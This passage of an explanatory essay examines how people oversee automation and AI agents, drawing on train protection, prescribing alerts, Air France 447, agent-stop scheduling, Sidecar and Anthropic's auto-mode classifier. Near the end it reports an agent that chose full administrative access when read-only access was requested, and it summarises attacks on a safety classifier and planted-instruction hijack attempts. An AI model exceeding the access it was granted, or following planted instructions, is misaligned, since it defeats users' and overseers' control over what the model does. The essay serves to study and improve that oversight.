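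The Strategy Group estimated the remaining risk from accidents that TPWS could influence at 0.66 "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year, which counts deaths plus injuries weighted by severity. Based on the values it used for preventing a death and avoiding damage, removing all of that risk would justify spending up to about £2.4 million a year. However, the group assumed that the industry had resolved its current problems with reset and continue. It also assumed a 2% chance that TPWS would fail to protect a train for any reason, including equipment faults and drivers wrongly switching it off. If about 2.5% of drivers were still resetting and continuing, 2% was too low even before adding the other causes.

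Train drivers still pass red signals regularly. RSSB counted 306 cases in 2024/25, 6% more than in the previous year. The count doesn't measure how drivers behaved after stopping.

### When a doctor cannot simply click through

Hospital software also stops people who may have good reasons to continue. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, a *passive alert* displays a warning without requiring a response. An *interruptive alert* makes her respond before she can continue, though one click may be enough. A *hard stop* prevents the prescription. Some designs are close to hard stops but let the doctor continue if she takes extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy.

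Doctors often override the softer alerts. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) noted in the background to *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that prescribers seldom responded to earlier systems for preventing drug interactions, so those systems had produced modest results.

Strom also led a trial of a nearly hard stop at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, involving warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can increase warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to the hospitals' standard practice. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes of seeing it.

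Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for either drug and that 342 of them triggered an alert, so the stop affected only about one in 26.

| | Alerts | Desired response | Drug reordered within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) | 128 (86.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) | 83 (42.8%) |

The nearly hard stop changed what clinicians did far more than a click-through warning could be expected to. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because two patients in the nearly hard stop group had received the antibiotic late and two had received warfarin late. The researchers considered these delays clinically important, although Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

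If clinicians in the nearly hard stop group had responded like those in the other group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The actual number was 111, so the stop changed roughly 85 decisions, with one known treatment delay for every 21 decisions changed. These figures don't show whether patients were better off overall, because the main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug, not whether a patient bled or recovered from an infection.

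The number of "desired responses" also doesn't show how many clinicians judged well, just as approval rates in Claude Code don't show how many users did. A clinician who reads the warning and chooses a safer antibiotic has made an informed takeover, but the measure also counts one who gives up because the stop is a nuisance and leaves the patient without the drug. Some of the 83 reorders may have been correct decisions for patients who needed both drugs.

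A stopped train is usually safer than one moving towards another train, but a patient with an infection may get worse while a prescription is blocked. A hard stop can therefore cause harm even when it works as intended, particularly if the person who could lift it is hard to reach. An agent that halts halfway through moving a live database can also cause harm this way.

Unlike most approval prompts, the pharmacist and the signaller also involve a second person who may know something the first doesn't. A toolkit that makes a user type "confirm" instead of "y" adds effort but no information. Calling a pharmacist also takes effort, but the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the drug or suggest another. The Philadelphia trial doesn't separate the effect of the extra effort from the effect of the pharmacist's input, so some of its success may have come simply from making the drug harder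 to order.

### People who were present but not ready

When a train's brakes come on automatically, the driver can find out what happened before moving again. With Google's early highway automation and the autopilot of Air France Flight 447, a person could have to take control without that pause.

In 2012, Google let some employees use automated cars for highway driving. They had agreed to watch the road in case they had to take over, but cameras in the cars showed some of them doing other things. One, travelling at 65 mph, searched the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. Google concluded that people came to trust the system too quickly. It gave up its plan to rely on them to take back control and set out to build cars that would not need them to.

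These employees knew that the technology was experimental and had promised to supervise it, so one might expect them to have been more careful than ordinary customers. Their lapses explain why Google lost confidence in the handoff, but they don't measure how often it would have failed, because they are individual examples without a count of the journeys on which people watched the road as promised. The employees also had to keep watching while nothing required them to act, which is harder than responding to a clear stop.

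The pilots of Air France Flight 447 did get a clear signal. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots took control at once and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift to support it. The captain returned to the cockpit, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

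In its 2012 final report, France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation, and never diagnosed the stall, even though a stall warning sounded for much of the time. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in applying the unreliable-airspeed procedure there.

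The crew responded immediately but took over without understanding the situation. Their response means this was not an ignored stop, and it was not unreviewed continuation either, because the automation was no longer flying. Anyone measuring only response time would have recorded a success. If the aircraft had been able to wait, as an agent at a payment page can, the crew could have worked out what was wrong before touching the controls.

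The co-pilots had not trained for the particular task that the automation left to them, and people can't lose a skill they have never practised. In that respect, the co-pilots resemble Bainbridge's later generations of operators. Later writers have often cited the crash as proof that automation erodes pilots' skills, but the accident alone can't show how much skill either pilot had lost, because nobody had tested them on this task before and after years of automated flying.

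Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely, and the investigators examined some of those flights. They show that crews could manage such a handoff, which we might have doubted if we had looked only at the crash. The 888 trains whose drivers did not reset and continue matter for the same reason. The safe flights don't show whether their crews were better prepared or faced easier conditions.

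RAIB's *Annual Report for 2024* compared accidents and incidents at Styal, Clapham Common and Stratford. In each, staff had struggled to go quickly from low mental load to the performance needed for a safety-critical task or an unexpected event. These staff were already on duty, unlike a user who has left an agent running in a hidden tab and gone away. An alert that brings that user back to her screen would put her in roughly the position these staff started from.

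## Trials of designs meant to make stops work

Researchers have tested a few ways to help people step in when automation stops, and have proposed many more. The trials with AI agents have mostly measured how long tasks took, where people's attention went and which design they liked, rather than how many mistakes people caught.

### When to stop

An agent that stops after every step saves its user little work, while one that stops only at the end may build everything on an early mistake. To find a schedule in between, Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including a hotel booking and a batch of invoices. Their supervision usually followed the same cycle:

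1. Confirm: the user checks whether the result looks right.
2. Diagnose: if it doesn't, she goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one.
3. Correct: she tells the agent what to change.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

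T[i, j] = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- C(j), the time the user needs to confirm the work after step j.
- P(no error), the chance that the agent has got every step since i right, which is the product of the steps' reliabilities.
- V(j), the expected time from step j to the end if the agent then makes the best choice of remaining stops. It is zero after the final check.
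- P(first error at m), the chance that the agent gets every step right until m and then fails.
- D(m), the time the user needs to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- F(m), the time she needs to explain the correction.
- R(m), the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- V(m − 1), the expected time from the last correct step to the end. The formula includes it because the agent can go wrong again when it redoes the work.

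A program works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and finds the stops that give the lowest total.

In one of the researchers' simulations, each step is 91% reliable, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. With two steps left, checking and repair take an expected 24.5 seconds if the agent stops after each step and 15.8 if it stops once after both. Both figures leave out F(m), which adds the same amount either way. Over a longer series of steps, an early error forces the agent to redo more work, so an extra stop can save time.

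### The trial

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with stops placed by the model. The model's stops cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them.

The extra stops helped mainly when the agent went wrong early, saving about 29% of the time. They saved 2% when it went wrong in the middle and added 4.5% when it went wrong late. The 13.54% figure comes only from runs that contained an error, because the one error-free run each person did had no counterpart to compare it with. With an agent that seldom fails, the same stops would usually just add time, so the model schedules fewer of them. At 99% reliability per step, it keeps only the final check in a 16-step task,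 although about 15% of such runs would contain an error.

The trial compared the model's stops only with a single check at the end, so it can't show that the formula places stops better than a simple rule such as stopping halfway.

The formula also counts the time the agent spends redoing work as the user's time. That made sense for participants who sat and waited, but the woman with the Lisbon booking is writing in another window and may not mind if her agent works for another minute. She may take more than a minute to notice an extra stop, and a 36-second delay would cancel the average saving.

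### A check that misses the error

In the model, a person who checks the work learns whether it is correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, however, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 runs. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent had chosen badly. In the other three, people playing the cooking game saw that something was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Similarly, the drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track had expected the car to act.

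A mistaken confirmation can also make an error harder to find later. Once the user confirms a state, the model treats every earlier step as correct and limits the search for errors to later steps. If the woman approves the Tuesday flight at the first stop and something looks wrong at the second, under this procedure she checks the hotel and the airport taxi but not the flight.

Suppose an agent takes five steps before it stops, and each is 95% reliable. The chance that it has made at least one error by then is

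1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

If a reviewer catches 39% of these errors, the share of silent defects that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught, about 14% of all runs continue with an error. If she catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 20% do. These detection rates come from other tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

To bring the figure down to 5%, she would have to catch about 78% of the errors, or the agent would have to be about 98.3% reliable at each step if she still caught 39%. More stops wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent stopped after each of the five steps, and she looked only at the newest step and caught 13.6% of the errors, about 20% of runs would still contain an error.

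People might catch more errors when they have less to check at once. With the model's stops, participants spent 38% less time on each confirmation, which could mean that checking became easier or that they checked less carefully. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many errors participants missed. In a survey, 81% agreed that the intermediate stops reduced errors, but respondents wouldn't have known about errors they overlooked. Guo and colleagues' agent, which predicts when users will want to step in, has the same weakness, because people rarely step in over mistakes they haven't noticed.

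### When nobody answers

Scheduled stops also depend on someone responding to them, and car regulators have had to plan for drivers who don't. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The details below are from the version that took effect in January 2023, but the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists several later amendments, the latest from January 2026.

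While the system is active, it does the driving. It must hand control back at planned points, such as a motorway exit, and in unplanned situations, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. To do so, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request. The car must simultaneously suspend any other activity on its built-in displays, such as a film the driver was watching.

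If the driver doesn't take over during this transition, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is meant to reduce the danger to its occupants and other road users. It might stop on the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better. It may change lanes only if this can be expected to minimise the risk, and normally not within the first three seconds of the manoeuvre.

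The United Nations doesn't allow a car to use the system above 60 km/h if it can't change lanes during such a manoeuvre, so what a car may do depends on how well it can handle a driver who doesn't take over. A similar rule for software might forbid an agent to start moving a live database unattended unless it can restore the old one.

The regulation makes safety depend less on whether drivers respond. It isn't evidence that they take over more often or more competently, because it sets requirements and doesn't measure their responses.

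Software agents can wait, cancel or continue when they get no answer, and the same choice can have very different effects:

| If nobody answers, the agent... | The Lisbon booking | A half-finished database move |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | The fare may rise, but the woman doesn't pay for the wrong flight | Customers go on using an incomplete database |
| Cancels | She has to start again | Customers still have an incomplete database unless the agent restores the old one |
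| Continues | She has a ticket, perhaps for the wrong day | The move finishes, along with any mistake in it |

Waiting is a sensible default for most purchases and deletions, but it has drawbacks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has picked the wrong flight, which would cost the woman £400, and that fares rise by £10 before she answers. If the agent continues without her, the expected loss is £20. If it waits and she is certain to spot a wrong flight, she loses only the £10. But if she has only a 39% chance of spotting it, the expected loss from waiting is about £22, slightly more than if the agent had continued. Someone who comes back hours later and approves the booking without looking pays the higher fare and gets almost no protection.

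An agent may also have something closer to a minimum risk manoeuvre. It could hold the fare without paying, if the airline allows that, or restore the database before it pauses. Some actions, such as sending most emails, can't be undone, so the agent has to stop before taking them. It could also send a reminder to the user's phone before it falls back on a default. But few people would let it close their other windows to get their attention, though the regulation requires something similar of a car's displays.

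### Keeping people near the work

The October 2026 study by Pu and colleagues tested whether people stay with a task if they have something useful to do while the agent runs. The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the agent's conversation, its reasoning and the work so far, then lists choices the agent made that the user's instructions left open and suggests ideas to explore. In the Lisbon booking, a chat like this might list the Tuesday arrival, which the agent chose because the request gave no date.

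Sidecar can't change the agent's work. The user can ask it questions or draft her next instruction there, and nothing reaches the agent until she sends it. The researchers abandoned an earlier version in which cards appeared and disappeared during waits, because the cards grabbed people's attention. They also tried to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to use.

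Sixteen people at a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Eight made short promotional videos, and the others built small web tools. The researchers told them to behave as they normally would while waiting, as long as they kept the agent's page open.

The 119 waits were short, with a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. These figures don't include every distraction, since one participant used a phone while keeping the agent on screen.

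Participants said they noticed the agent finishing because they were already on the page, so Sidecar may help with the first step of a handoff, noticing that the agent has stopped. It may also help people understand what the agent has done. Six participants said it helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. In the other condition, one of them had realised what the agent was building only when the finished interface appeared.

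But the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many unwanted decisions people missed. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. If Sidecar's list left out a bad decision, they might be less likely to find it than if they had read the agent's work themselves. The web-agent display with green ticks had made people more confident in wrong answers, and a list of decisions to review could do the same if people assume that everything else is fine.

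The extra involvement also took effort. Participants' median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop when each suggestion led to another. A designer without a coding background kept getting questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent.

Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and one session isn't enough to tell whether that interest would last. The waits were also too short to tell us much about longer absences. Someone who starts a task at six in the evening and goes home, for example, won't see a panel beside the agent.

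### Letting software handle the routine actions

If people stop reading prompts because most are harmless, an automated checker could decide the routine cases and leave people the rare ones that need judgement. Anthropic's main evidence for this approach is that its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and that this rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The company also describes a case from its own work in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

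A company can also improve a checker for all its users at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen it. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the examples Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't. But any remaining flaw also affects all users, and no one is asked to review a dangerous action that the checker approves.

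Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence for the checker than it seems. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

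This division of work would give people the rare events to review, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events.

However, a rare prompt needn't be one that is rarely justified. Suppose a checker flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, and passes everything it flags to the user. If ten actions in every 1,000 are dangerous, she sees about 13 prompts, and nine of them concern real danger. She has good reason to read each one carefully. If only ten in every 100,000 are dangerous, she sees about 409 prompts, and only one in 46 is justified. The same checker could therefore make prompts well worth reading with a careless agent and easy to dismiss with a reliable one. (The two rates come from different tests, and auto mode itself sends most refusals back to the agent rather than to the user.)

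Trials provide little evidence of how serious the objection is. When Yan had a model remove eight harmless prompts, people blocked no more of the overreach, but the session was far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

Britain's railways are some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Most train drivers almost never experience an automatic stop at a red signal, yet few of the drivers who were stopped reset the system and drove on. But they only had to follow a rule and call the signaller, which is much simpler than reviewing an agent's work. A rare approval prompt would be more like that stop if it also showed the user whom to ask.

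### Proposals for helping reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single change will be enough, and propose combining deliberate friction, training and changes to working schedules. Many of their proposals come from research on other kinds of AI and automation. In the table, "none reported" means their paper describes no trial of the proposal with people overseeing agents.

| Proposal | Trials with agents |
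|---|---|
| Record your own decision before seeing the agent's | None reported |
| Answer a question about the work before approving it | None reported, though Ghosh and colleagues tested similar questions on AI-written plans, with unclear results |
| Choose between several options instead of approving or rejecting one | None reported |
| Train people to recognise typical AI errors | None reported, but feedback on missed defects preceded better results in *Looks Fine to Me* |
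| Train people to notice when their attention is fading | None reported |
| Do the work regularly without AI | None reported |
| Take compulsory breaks | None reported |
| Rotate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | None reported |
| Share long or high-stakes tasks between shifts | None reported |
| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Researchers have used them to measure reviewers, but the paper reports no trial of them as a way to keep reviewers alert |

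The feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* is promising for training, but the experiment didn't test whether the improvement lasted beyond the session.

Breaks and rotation don't rely on a tired person to notice that she is tired. But a reviewer who takes over halfway through a long run also faces a handoff, and she needs time to catch up, which Bainbridge's operators got by arriving early. Without that time, rotation could replace a tired reviewer with one who doesn't know what the agent has been doing.

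To work, friction has to make people think about the right thing. Asking the woman, before she sees the agent's booking, to write down when she needs to be in Lisbon might do that, because she would then have "Sunday" in front of her when the screen showed "Tuesday". Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users might switch off even a measure that works.

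Employers could plant errors to check whether people are still catching mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

Planting a few errors would give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If she catches five out of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. An employer could get a better estimate by planting many more, but reviewers would then have more reason to look for errors, and the test would probably overstate how well they do when errors are rare.
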